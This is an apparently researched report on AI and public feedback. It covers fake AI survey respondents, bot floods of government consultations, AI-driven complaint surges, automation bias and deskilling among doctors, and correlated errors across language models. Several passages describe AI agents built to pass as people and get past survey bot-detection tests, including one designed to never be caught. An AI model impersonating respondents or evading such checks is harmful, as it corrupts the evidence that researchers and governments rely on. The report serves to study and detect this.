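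Fake answers could also mislead a government that tests its policies by experiment. Westwood had the program answer the questions from an earlier study of whether Americans are less willing to support a military strike on a democracy. When the target was a democracy, support was about 9 points lower among real people and about 34 points lower with the program. The program identified the purpose of the study in more than 84% of trials, and its answers tended to confirm what the researchers expected.

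These tests show that AI can produce convincing answers, but not that it could join a panel and stay there. To save time, Westwood generated the answers without the part of the program that fills in web pages, although he demonstrated the whole process separately. He also acknowledges that an attacker would have to create accounts and get them into the sample.

### The dispute over contamination

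Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026) quotes Westwood's much stronger conclusion: "We can no longer trust that survey responses are coming from real people." Others soon reported possible cases of AI-generated responses. In *Will online behavioral research follow the fate of online survey research?*, Van der Stigchel, Strauch and colleagues (2026) found that data from several of the 39 participants in a reaction-time experiment looked more like simulated data than human data. The sample is very small, and odd reaction times are weak evidence of AI.

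Westwood and Samuel Frederick answered with a letter, *Empirical evidence that AI survey contamination is real and substantial* (2026). They audited one platform, using typing speed and pasted text to identify answers written with AI help. According to *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), Westwood and Frederick projected that a 4.4% rate of AI help would inflate a result by 2.3 percentage points.

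Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that this work confuses three different things:

- a person who asks a chatbot for help with some answers;
- an AI agent that completes a survey after a person gives it the link;
- an AI agent that works inside a managed panel without human involvement, survey after survey, and escapes detection.

Westwood demonstrated the second. Rothschild, Barari and their co-authors argue that nobody in this debate has tested the third, which would require an agent to build a believable account history and avoid checks on its device and its behaviour over time. They add that Westwood and Frederick did not publish their questionnaire or sampling method, and may have counted answers that routine quality checks would have removed.

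The distinction is sound, and it matters for feedback signals because someone who uses a chatbot to tidy up a complaint about late payments still has the complaint, while an agent has no experience of late payments to report. The objection about secrecy is only partly fair to Westwood, who released the code that generates answers but withheld the scripts that submit them, to prevent misuse.

Two of the five critics declare competing interests. Andrew Gordon works for Prolific, a large online panel company, and David Rothschild used to advise it. PNAS, the journal that published Westwood's paper, rejected the critics' reply in May 2026, so they released it themselves.

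### What field studies found

Prolific also funded a large search for AI agents. In *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (2026), Gordon and colleagues recruited 5,200 respondents through 10 platforms. Their software flagged 11–16% of respondents on Amazon's Mechanical Turk and at most 1% on each of the other platforms. The flagged answers were poor, which suggests older kinds of bots rather than chatbots. Differences in how carefully real people answered affected data quality several times more than AI did.

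In a trial, Prolific's software correctly identified 125 surveys completed by AI and 124 completed by people. But in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, Westwood objects that nobody can verify the results because Prolific has not given outside researchers access to the software.

In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) first tried their tests on 211 people in person, then kept five that those people almost always passed and AI agents often failed. Only 2.4% of the people failed any of the five. Online, 6% of respondents failed at least one test on Prolific, 41% on MTurk and between 8.6% and 19.6% on five other platforms. Some of those who failed online were probably people who had pasted text or looked up answers. The online samples were small, at 76 to 205 respondents per platform,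 and Prolific's failure rate was not significantly higher than the rate in person. The researchers published their data.

Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, surveyed 250 people in mid-2025 and recorded their typing and pasting. They found no autonomous agents, but they did find signs of AI help in under 10% of responses on Prolific and over 80% on MTurk.

Sehgal and colleagues gathered more direct evidence by matching the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers, who all used ChatGPT at least weekly, with 712,930 submissions made between December 2022 and February 2026. ChatGPT had contributed to answers in 1% of submissions, and the researchers detected no rise over time. About two-thirds of the workers had used it for a submission at least once, but 5% of them accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. The true rate of AI use could be higher, because three-quarters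 of the workers also used other AI services that the researchers couldn't see. The rate across Prolific as a whole could also be lower, because many workers use ChatGPT less often than these did.

| Study | What it counted | Prolific | MTurk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gordon and colleagues | Respondents flagged as AI agents | 1% or less | 11–16% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Respondents who failed at least one of five AI tests | 6% | 41% |
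| Xu and Malkin | Respondents with signs of AI help in a written answer | Under 10% | Over 80% |
| Sehgal and colleagues | Submissions with visible help from ChatGPT | 1% | Not studied |

Contamination therefore seems low on the best panels and severe on MTurk, which stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026. If 1% of answers were fake and a survey showed an even split, true opposition could be anywhere from about 49.5% to 50.5%, a difference that would rarely matter.

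All these counts could miss a good enough agent, so Zhang and colleagues asked independent experts to build agents that would escape detection. The tests caught all six agents whose designers had not seen the survey. They also caught every unassisted agent that used an expanded version of Westwood's instructions. A seventh designer, who knew the tests and could practise on them, built an agent that the tests never caught. It took 22.5 minutes per survey and cost $6.23 to run, compared with the $1 that participants earned.

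That cost would deter someone who wanted to make money from surveys, but not a campaign or a foreign government, which could buy 52 such responses for about $324. Getting 52 accounts into the right sample would be harder.

Surveys open to anyone lack even that protection, and many government consultations are just as open. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes a foot-health survey that its organisers advertised on social media and through professional groups in September 2025. They expected about 60 responses and had received 32 after three weeks. In the fourth week the total jumped to 2,334, and they suspected that AI had generated most of the responses.

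Doubts about fake answers can weaken a survey even when few of its answers are fake. New Instruments' *Who Answered This Survey?* cites a March 2026 poll in which 80% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that bots were answering surveys used for public decisions. Verasight, which conducted the poll, sells access to a panel of verified people. A minister who disliked a poll could use this concern to dismiss it, much as politicians have exploited doubts about recordings, but the experiments on false claims of fakery did not test this.

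### Replacing people with simulations

Some organisations deliberately use a language model in place of human respondents. They describe a person to the model by details such as age, income and political party, and record the answers it predicts that person would give.

In an early test in 2023, political scientists had ChatGPT imitate 7,530 real participants in a long-running American election survey and rate their feelings towards groups such as Muslims, immigrants and Republicans. The overall averages were close to the real ones. But when the researchers estimated how those feelings varied with characteristics such as age and race, 48% of the estimates differed significantly from those based on real people, and about a third of those that differed pointed in the opposite direction. The same questions also gave different results in July than in April because the underlying model had changed,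 so a government that tracked opinion this way could mistake a model update for a change in public opinion.

That model is long out of date, and later evidence is more favourable. Steve Bickley, of Queensland University of Technology, describes a 2026 study in *Nature* led by the psychologist Ashwini Ashokkumar. Her team asked GPT-4 to predict the results of 70 American experiments with almost 120,000 participants. Its predictions correlated strongly with the real results, but the effects it predicted were about twice as large as the real ones. Combining its forecasts with human ones worked better than using either alone.

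Simulations seem less accurate when an effect differs between groups or circumstances. *The AI interviewer* cites a repeat of 154 psychology experiments in which GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, which are effects that depend on a second factor. For example, a policy that helps most people but hurts one group produces an interaction.

Ashokkumar's experiments tested how people respond to different messages, which past behaviour predicts well, but it is a poor guide to a new grievance because nobody has yet recorded the cause. Suppose 80% of people in each of a city's ten districts have usually been satisfied with the benefits office. A new computer system then starts paying people late in one district, and satisfaction there falls to 40%. A simulation based on past surveys would still predict 80% everywhere. It would be right in nine districts and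 wrong by only 4 points on average, but it would miss the one failure officials needed to know about. Giving the model recent news would help only if someone had already reported the late payments. A survey of real people could detect the drop before anyone reported the problem, if it reached enough people in that district.

Simulated answers are still useful for trying out a questionnaire before real people see it. The American Association for Public Opinion Research, the pollsters' professional body, commissioned *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, in which Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues (2026) warn of particularly serious risks if simulated answers are used beyond clearly labelled pretests, pilots and exploratory work. They would require researchers to disclose how many human respondents a survey had.

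### Verification and its costs

Panel companies can check people as well as their answers. Verasight's *Solving the existential threat of large language models to online survey research* lists the company's requirements, including a verified mobile number, a match with public records, and a consistent location. In *The Collection of High-Quality Online Data*, Celebi, Exley and colleagues (2026) suggest recruiting widely for a first survey and inviting back only people who gave high-quality answers.

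The results from Sehgal and colleagues also support checking people. Excluding the 5% of workers with the most assisted submissions would have cut the share of assisted submissions from 1% to 0.4%. Those workers currently have little reason to stop, because researchers paid for 99.6% of the assisted submissions they approved or rejected, including all 60 from studies whose instructions clearly prohibited AI.

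Better panels charge more, but Gordon and colleagues found that panels run directly by one company cost the least per response of acceptable quality.

Random samples of addresses give stronger protection because the researcher decides whom to invite, so a fraudster can't volunteer. Westwood thinks such samples are probably immune to the attack he describes. Someone who was invited could still ask a chatbot for help with an online form, though an interviewer at the door would make that difficult. But researchers must pay for postage and reminders, or for interviewers' wages and travel, and much of that money goes on households that never answer. The long decline in response rates has made this defence, the best against AI, more expensive. To get 1,000 interviews, researchers must approach 2,000 households at a response rate of 50%, and 5,000 at 20%.

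Stricter checks can also exclude real people. Westwood warns that harder puzzles would screen out less educated people and non-native speakers. Tchernichovski and Jacoby expect that undocumented workers, political minorities and others with a reason to avoid official registers will refuse biometric checks. A survey about immigration enforcement that required a face scan might contain no bots, but it would get very few answers from the people most likely to know of abuses.

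## Counts of automated submissions to governments

Governments also gather opinions through public consultations, which usually have fewer safeguards than survey panels because anyone with the link can respond. In 2023 someone exploited this on a very large scale in the UK.

### The vaping consultation

On 12 October 2023 the UK government asked the public about plans to restrict disposable vapes and to ban tobacco sales to anyone born since the start of 2009. It received 118,756 responses in eight weeks. *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024) records that officials attributed 90,835 of them (76%) to bots and discarded them, leaving 27,921. Of the remaining respondents who answered the question on disposable vapes, 79.6% wanted restrictions and 18% did not.

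Nason Maani and Anna Gilmore, public health researchers at the universities of Edinburgh and Bath, later obtained details of the discarded entries through a freedom of information request. They published their study in the journal *Tobacco Control* in October 2026. If officials had counted every response, 81.3% would have appeared to oppose the restrictions, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026). With the bots' entries excluded, supporters outnumbered opponents by more than four to one.

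Officials could not have corrected this result from the totals alone, because with 76% of responses fake and 81% apparently opposed to restrictions, opposition among the real responses could have been anywhere from about a fifth to 100%. They had to find the individual fakes, which was easy because the fakes didn't follow the path the online form takes a person through, and many were duplicates that arrived rapidly from a few internet addresses. None of the 90,835 fakes included a written comment. All but two answered just three questions, and over 99.9% of those opposed restrictions.

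Headlines about "AI bots", such as *Most responses to smoking bill consultation 'generated by AI bots'* (Bowthorpe, 2026), may overstate the technology, because a short script can tick the same three boxes thousands of times without any AI. Bot Mutiny notes that the study doesn't identify what generated the entries. The case is good evidence that automated submissions can outnumber real ones, but not that a language model has fooled a government.

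The health department said its controls had worked, and the ban on disposable vapes went ahead. But Maani has pointed out that catching crude bots reveals little about how many subtler ones get through. A language model could have written a different comment for each entry, and its operator could have spread the entries over eight weeks and thousands of addresses.

Outsiders also can't check whether the department's filter discarded genuine responses. The department refused to release the full set of responses because of the cost, and withheld the flagged entries' metadata under exemptions for national security and law enforcement. It has some reason for secrecy, since a published filter is easier to evade. But a government that can discard three-quarters of responses on evidence it won't release could also discard responses from real opponents. A campaign website that forwarded its supporters'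 answers from its own server might leave traces similar to those of the flagged entries. Nothing suggests that this happened in 2023, but only the department has the data that could rule it out.

Maani and Gilmore could not determine who sent the entries. They suspect a coordinated campaign because the answers were so uniform, and note that the tobacco industry has organised mass submissions before. In an earlier UK consultation on plain cigarette packaging, 665,989 of 668,433 responses came from campaigns. Davey (2023), in *Quarter of submissions from vape users to Australian inquiry parrot text*, reports that 26% of individual vape users' submissions to an Australian consultation contained text from an industry campaign's template. Template letters are sent by real people who may believe what they send, so a government has less excuse for ignoring them than for ignoring bots.

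Accusations of automation are hard to settle without technical evidence. Génération Sans Tabac's *Philip Morris used AI to flood the European tobacco consultation* accuses manufacturers of presenting their own interests as the views of citizens. The Critic, a British magazine, replied to similar accusations that 18,480 responses is not unusual for a tax affecting tens of millions of people, and that 4.6 million people answered a 2018 European Union consultation on daylight saving time. The comparison is fair, but even a small consultation can contain fake responses.

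Removing bots doesn't make a consultation representative. Only 248 of the 27,025 individuals left in the UK sample were aged 13 to 17, although much of the policy concerned teenagers. Over 70% of the teenagers who answered thought higher prices would reduce vaping among young people, compared with 42% of all respondents.

### Eighty-four suspected floods

The widest search for flooding comes from Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*. They covered 12 countries and 13 areas of government, including courts, taxes, benefits and information requests. For each combination of country and area, a language model with web search proposed services that might be receiving more or longer submissions because of AI. This produced 2,288 candidates. Language models then gathered evidence on 2,210 of them and recommended which to keep, and Schmitz made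 the final decisions. A case had to meet three conditions:

- AI could plausibly make the service easier to use in some specific way.
- Official statements or another good source showed a matching change in demand.
- The government body, or a reputable outside source such as an established newspaper, publicly attributed that change to AI.

Eighty-four cases in 11 jurisdictions qualified. Government officials blamed AI in 58 of them, and only outside sources did so in the other 26. Courts and legal services were the largest group, with 19 cases.

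In 87% of cases, people used AI to produce sophisticated text with little effort and handled the rest themselves. Schmitz and colleagues found no clear sign yet of AI agents navigating government websites on their own. Submissions became more complex in 76 cases and more numerous in 50, with both changes in 42. Most of the people involved seemed to act in good faith. The exceptions included Brazilians who applied for disability benefits with AI-generated medical certificates, and organised campaigns that sent masses of information requests or challenges to voters' registrations.

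These figures can't establish how much flooding AI causes. A case could enter the dataset only if someone had blamed AI, which partly explains why officials blame it in most cases. Only 25 cases have any figures for volume over time, and some of those rises began before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. The 84 cases out of 2,288 candidates can't be read as a rate either, because the language model had picked candidates that looked likely to be affected, and most were excluded because nobody had publicly blamed AI. The true number could be much higher, since officials wouldn't notice that AI had helped someone with a short form.

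Schmitz and colleagues argue that any other explanation would require officials in many countries and services to have made the same mistake independently. But their judgements may not be independent, because officials everywhere have read about chatbots, and an office with a growing backlog has a reason to blame chatbots instead of its own delays. Officials are probably more reliable when they describe what a submission looks like than when they explain why more are arriving, because they can see the text but not the sender's motive.

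The strain so far has been moderate. Schmitz and colleagues found overworked staff and calls for bigger budgets, but nothing worse than some earlier mass comment campaigns had caused. The more serious cases involved courts and objections to tax valuations, where officials must by law process claims and a successful one is worth money. These services had few limits on the length or number of submissions, because the difficulty of writing one had kept numbers down.

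### Rising complaints and their rival explanations

The Housing Ombudsman, which investigates complaints about social landlords in England, has had one of the steepest rises in cases, with a report in Housing Today's *All Housing Ombudsman articles* putting the increase at 500% since 2021–22. Richard Blakeway, the ombudsman at the time, suspected that AI played some part. In *Will complaint-handling be one of the first social landlord services exposed*, he describes a sharp rise in referrals one August, when his office heard that residents might be using AI to escalate complaints.

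Bad housing probably explains much of the longer rise. Eichler (2025), in *Housing ombudsman raises alarm over 474% surge in repair complaints*, reports that complaints about living conditions rose 474% between 2019–20 and 2024–25, and that 72% stemmed from poor practice such as delays and missing records. An earlier review, quoted in Local Government Lawyer's *Housing Ombudsman reveals “sobering” 323% rise in severe maladministration findings*, attributed a "huge spike" to poor conditions, new laws, media attention and the inquest into the death of Awaab Ishak, a two-year-old whose family's flat was full of mould. The inquest ended in November 2022, the month ChatGPT appeared, so comparing complaints before and after that date can't separate the effect of the inquest from that of ChatGPT.

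Complaints about other public services have risen more recently. The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman's *News from the Ombudsman* reports 27,625 complaints about English councils in 2025–26, up 33% in a year, with increases in every service. One would expect such a broad rise if complaining had become easier, but not if the cause were specific to one service, such as a new housing law. A general squeeze on council budgets, however, could also have increased complaints about every service.

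Complaints jumped similarly in Wales, where the Public Services Ombudsman for Wales received 4,507 in 2025–26, 27% more than the year before and 47% more than three years earlier. Growth therefore averaged about 8% a year in the two years before the jump. People taking a few years to adopt generative AI could explain the acceleration, but so could a sudden decline in health services. Complaints had also tripled over 20 years, so they were rising for years before generative AI.

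Schmitz and colleagues report that some German social courts, which hear disputes over benefits and pensions, attribute most of a 55% rise in caseload in 2025 to AI-generated claims. Some letters ran to more than 4,000 pages, which is hard to explain without AI, but the rise in cases could more easily have other causes, such as benefit offices refusing more applications. Courts that blame AI for a surge also may not be typical.

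The causes can also reinforce each other. The Property Ombudsman handles complaints about British estate and letting agents. Its head, Lesley Horton, points to greater awareness of rights, housing reform and AI together (Horton, in *The new reality of property complaints*). In Letting Agent Today's *Renters Rights Act triggers huge rise in complaints about letting agents* (2026), she stresses the effect of the new law. A tenant who hears about a new right and asks a chatbot to draft a complaint might not have complained if either had been missing, so nobody can sensibly assign that complaint to one cause.

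Examining the submissions themselves would give better evidence. US federal court filings are public, and Schmitz and colleagues cite a study of these courts that found a "dramatic increase" since 2022 in the share and average length of cases brought by people without lawyers. Ombudsmen could also ask complainants anonymously whether they used AI, once their cases had closed. The Negotiator's *Consumers won't have to declare use of AI, rules Ombudsman* reports that the Property Ombudsman has ruled out compulsory declarations, partly to avoid unnecessary barriers to legitimate complaints.

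### Buried grievances or hidden ones

Letting agents say that AI has made tenants' complaints worse. *AI fuelling rise in overblown and inaccurate tenant complaints, agents warn* (Partington, 2026) reports that agents who used to settle problems with a phone call now receive long, intricate letters, sometimes without grounds. Agents have an interest in this view because they are the people tenants complain about. But a long letter full of irrelevant law takes longer to read than a short one, and it may obscure a real problem, such as a broken boiler.

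A rise in complaints could instead mean that AI is helping people make justified complaints that paperwork used to deter. Schmitz and colleagues note that reports rose by 33% when Boston introduced an app for requesting city services. The number of problems to report, such as potholes, had presumably not increased. The researchers also write that some governments tolerate or even deliberately maintain difficult procedures because these keep claims down. If people have long put up with damp flats or wrong benefit decisions because they could not write a formal letter, a rise in complaints means the feedback signal is getting stronger.

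Both readings can be true of the same office. Suppose an ombudsman can investigate 1,000 complaints a year and receives that many, of which 600 are justified. Chatbots then make complaining easier, and 2,000 arrive, of which 900 are justified. If staff choose 1,000 at random, they will uphold about 450. More people with real grievances have come forward, but the office upholds a quarter fewer complaints than before. To get back to 600, it would have to investigate about 1,330.

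Sorting complaints before investigating them could help if the office does it accurately enough. If a quick check removed half of the unjustified complaints and no justified ones, staff who investigated 1,000 of the remaining complaints would uphold about 620. If the same check also removed one in five justified complaints, they would uphold about 570, fewer than before the surge.

In the example, hundreds of people with good cases wait longer or get nothing, which is a serious loss for them. But 1,000 investigations are still plenty for learning that one landlord keeps ignoring damp, as long as staff choose cases fairly and someone looks for patterns. Comparisons over time or between places suffer more than this kind of learning does. If chatbot use spreads faster in one city than in another, complaints there will rise faster even if its landlords are no worse.

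A surge in groundless complaints should lower the share that investigators uphold. At the Housing Ombudsman, the share of complaint-handling findings that went against landlords fell from 84% in 2023–24 to 77% in 2024–25, Local Government Lawyer reports. The ombudsman credited better practice by landlords. The overall rate of findings against landlords fell by only two percentage points (Housing Ombudsman (2025)). Neither fall suggests that groundless complaints had overwhelmed the office, although the figures stop in March 2025 and decisions lag behind complaints.

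Schmitz and colleagues found no evidence that claimants in the German courts had become more likely to succeed. But if the success rate stayed the same while cases rose by 55%, then 55% more people won. Published success rates for the new claims would settle much of the argument.

### How governments respond

Governments had explicitly responded to flooding in 56% of the cases Schmitz and colleagues collected, mostly in small ways such as issuing guidance. They made submitting harder in 14 cases, made minor changes to the service in 13, and introduced their own AI tools in 21.

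| Response | How quickly a government can use it | Whom it may silence |
|---|---|---|
| Fees | Quickly, if people can already pay online | People with little money |
| Limits on submissions per person or internet address | Quickly | People with several real problems; people who share a connection |
| Identity checks | Slowly, unless a digital identity system exists | People without documents; people who fear reprisals |
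| More staff | As fast as budgets and hiring allow | Nobody directly, though waits may grow meanwhile |
| AI triage | Fairly quickly for one task, slowly for a whole process | People with unusual or badly described problems |
| Structured forms | Often years | People whose problem fits none of the boxes |

Fees are a poor way to stop a well-funded campaign. At £1 each, the 90,835 entries in the vaping consultation would have cost about £91,000, which an industry could easily afford, but the fee and the trouble of paying it might deter someone with a passing concern. Fees work better against people who file repeatedly for small gains, although in many places the law forbids charging for welfare applications.

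Governments can quickly restrict internet addresses, as Japanese authorities did when they blocked some during a consultation on energy policy. But these restrictions can block everyone who shares an address in a library or hostel. Tests that ask visitors to prove they are human no longer reliably keep software out.

Identity checks can stop one person from posing as thousands. Schmitz and colleagues recommend them for the most exposed services, partly because the checks could also save people work by filling in known details. But they don't stop a real person from sending a 4,000-page letter. As with verified surveys, the checks may keep away the people with the most reason to complain about the authorities.

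Structured forms make submissions shorter and easier to count, but tick boxes are also the easiest part for a simple bot to fill in. In the vaping case, the suspicious entries stood out because they had no written comments. People also use free text to report harms that officials didn't think to ask about, so a consultation with only tick boxes would be more likely to miss those harms.

*AI triage* means using software to sort submissions by subject or urgency before a person decides on them. British planning authorities use AI to gauge opinion across large numbers of comments, and Brazil uses it to spot fake medical certificates. The Property Ombudsman uses AI to manage the volume and complexity of its complaints. Triage is less likely than a fee to discourage people from writing, but its mistakes are harder to notice. Someone whose complaint is ranked last may see only a long wait, while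 a person who cannot pay a fee knows why their complaint was not considered. If many offices buy the same software, it could rank the same kind of complaint too low in all of them.

The Housing Ombudsman has mostly raised capacity, which landlords pay for directly. It increased their annual fee by 20%, from £8.03 to £9.64 per home, and set a limit of 18 months for any case (Housing Ombudsman, 2026). It is also exploring charges that reward landlords who handle complaints well. Charging landlords deters nobody from complaining and gives landlords a reason to make repairs sooner. Tenants still bear some of the cost, because landlords' money comes largely from rent.

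The Housing Ombudsman's *Business Plan 2026-27 consultation feedback report* (2026) records broad support for clearing the backlog through shorter, "focused" investigations, but both residents and landlords worried that faster decisions would be less fair. They wanted more technology, with people still making the decisions. Only 131 people and organisations completed the consultation survey, although the ombudsman's publicity had reached an audience of more than 10 million. Many consultations still receive too few responses to need protection from flooding.

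Schmitz and colleagues think it plausible that governments will resort to fees and similar barriers in an emergency, because building capacity takes too long once a surge has begun. They think such measures would usually keep services running, although they did not measure whether any response in their dataset had worked. For feedback signals, barriers are more worrying than the floods themselves, because they would stop some complaints from being made rather than delay them as a backlog does, and the office would then record falling demand.

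Fees for information requests would be especially harmful, because journalists and researchers use those requests to find failures that officials haven't disclosed. Australia's government considered bringing such fees back, citing a surge in AI-generated requests, and opponents called its plans undemocratic. Maani and Gilmore needed several attempts at a free request to find out what the bots had submitted to the vaping consultation.

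## Experiments on people who rely on AI for judgement

An office that uses AI to sort complaints still depends on its staff to notice when the software ranks a serious one last. If automation bias leads them to accept whatever the software recommends, that complaint may be ignored. The best recent experiments on automation bias tested doctors, because written medical cases have known answers that let researchers count the mistakes.

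### Noticing the AI's mistakes

In the summer of 2025, researchers asked 44 doctors in Pakistan to diagnose six written cases in 75 minutes. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, but the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations offered to half of the doctors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that doctors offered the flawed advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, while those offered error-free advice scored 84.9%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points. If the errors didn't affect scores on the other three cases, the loss on the flawed cases averaged about 28 points. About 70% of each group chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

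The trial had no group without AI, so it can't separate the harm of bad advice from the lack of good advice. A doctor who would have missed a diagnosis anyway does no worse after hearing a wrong one, but still scores lower than a colleague who was told the right diagnosis.

An earlier experiment with 27 radiologists has the same limitation but shows how trust builds up. The radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Explanations may not help much. In a study of 457 clinicians cited by *From model failure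 to system harm*, biased AI cut diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and images explaining the AI's decisions did not significantly reduce the loss.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 46 doctors working in dermatology answered 16 questions each. They first answered alone, then saw an AI system's answer with its sources and could change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

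In 48 of the 736 decisions, the doctor was right at first and the AI was wrong. Doctors kept their own answer in 31 of these. They did so in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the cited sources supported the AI's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not vary the citations at random, so doctors who were already unsure may have judged the sources more generously. Still, the result suggests that offices may be wrong to treat links to sources as a safeguard.

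In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimating the proportion of tumour cells in samples dropped a correct judgement for wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. The 560 include every case where the AI was right. Counted that way, the dermatology doctors' much higher rate would fall to about 2%. Time pressure did not make the pathology experts give in more often, but it seemed to make their errors larger.

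Officials may be more vulnerable than doctors. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), the computer scientist Allan Tucker points out that an expert who overrules an AI and turns out to be wrong has to defend that choice, so agreeing can feel safer. A benefits officer has the same incentive and often less chance to learn from mistakes, because someone whose claim is wrongly refused may not come back. Case histories of officials who trusted faulty systems are more direct evidence about officials than experiments on doctors are.

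### Losing the skill to notice

People who can spot an AI's mistakes today might lose that ability if they stop practising. The best-known evidence is a 2025 study of colonoscopies by Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. Doctors performing a colonoscopy look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced AI that helps detect adenomas, and doctors then used it for some procedures but not others.

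The study compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced with 648 done without it in the three months after. The share in which doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, according to Margaret Zhou's review of the study, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025). Each of the 19 doctors had already done more than 2,000 procedures.

This before-and-after design can't show that AI caused the fall, because there was no comparison group of doctors who never used it. Anything else that changed that winter could be responsible. Venet Osmani, another computer scientist quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, notes that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after AI was introduced, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. The study did not report how long they spent looking. Patients also differed between the two periods, although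 one difference should have raised the detection rate, because the later group included more men, who are more likely to have adenomas.

The results with AI switched on also suggest that something besides lost skill was involved. The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists* gives a detection rate of 25.3% for those procedures, lower than the doctors had achieved without AI a few months earlier. AI usually raises the detection rate. In the 44 randomised trials that Margaret Zhou cites, it was 44.7% with AI and 36.7% without.

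Three months is also a short time for doctors with an average of 28 years' experience to lose an ability. They may instead have changed their habits, perhaps by searching the screen less actively. An eye-tracking study found that doctors' eyes moved less when AI was helping them.

Two other studies found no decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) covers three years of results from a Japanese centre that installed AI in half of its examination rooms.

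| Study | Unaided procedures | When doctors worked unaided | Detection rate without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced doctors | 1,443 | While using AI for other patients | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced doctors | 2,120 | After AI was removed | 28.3% before, 27.2% after |
| Norway, less experienced doctors | 1,154 | After AI was removed | 31.9% before, 36.3% after |
| Japan | 2,356 | While AI was in use in other rooms | Did not decline over time |

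The Norwegian study counted polyps of at least 5 mm instead of adenomas, so its rates are not directly comparable with the Polish ones. The apparent improvement among its less experienced doctors disappeared after adjustment for differences between patients.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish decline may have been real but temporary, since they tested doctors only after removing the AI. The Japanese result counts against even a temporary decline, though doctors there gained three years of experience during the study, which could have hidden a loss of skill. The Norwegian result is also too imprecise to rule out a fall from 28% to about 23% among experienced doctors, nearly as large as the fall in Poland.

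Randomised experiments give clearer evidence on whether AI interferes with practice. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave some participants an AI assistant while they solved fraction problems, then removed it without warning for the last three. In the first experiment, those who had used AI solved 57% of the final problems and the others solved 74%. The true effect is probably smaller, because the researchers excluded people who did badly on the practice problems, and weak participants with AI could avoid exclusion by copying its answers. The researchers excluded 43 people from the group without AI and only 6 from the group with it.

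A second experiment, with 585 participants, fixed this by testing everyone before any of them used the AI. The gap shrank to six percentage points (71% against 77%) but was still statistically significant. People who had used AI also skipped slightly more problems, but that difference could easily have been due to chance. Most of the harm was among those who said they had used the AI mainly to get answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints. Participants chose how to use the AI, so this difference may partly reflect motivation.

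The experiments show that people learn less from practice when AI does the work for them, although the participants spent only about 15 minutes on the task and their pay did not depend on their answers. This matters most for newcomers, because an experienced caseworker who starts using AI has already learned to recognise a bad decision, while a trainee who uses it from the start may never learn to.

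Evidence over longer periods is harder to interpret. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of a programming contest website from 2018 to 2025. Ordinary users whose practice style suggested AI use improved more slowly, but this pattern did not appear among users linked to elite competition teams. It is unclear whether AI use caused the slower improvement, because people who are improving slowly have more reason to ask for help.

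### Sharing the same mistakes

A person who misses an AI's error does less damage if a colleague using a different system catches it. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues tested how often different models give the same wrong answer. In one set of 71 models answering 14,042 multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Choosing at random among the three wrong options would have produced 33%. In a second set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, against 13% at random.

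Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so people taking these tests would probably also choose the same wrong answer more often than chance. It is more worrying that more accurate models made more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. As AI improves, it may therefore make fewer mistakes, but a second system may be less useful for catching those that remain. Kim and colleagues also found that a model used to grade others tended to overrate those less accurate than itself, because it marked answers as correct when it had made the same mistake. An agency that used one AI to audit another could have the same problem.

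They then simulated employers who each used a randomly chosen model to select the best quarter of applicants for interview. Even with 20 employers, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the employers had chosen independently. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable for the job, but a good candidate whom one model underrated would have had trouble finding an employer whose model rated them higher.

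*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even closer agreement. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. The best single model scored 90.5%, but a majority vote scored only 84.3%. Part of the majority vote's shortfall comes from giving weaker models an equal vote.

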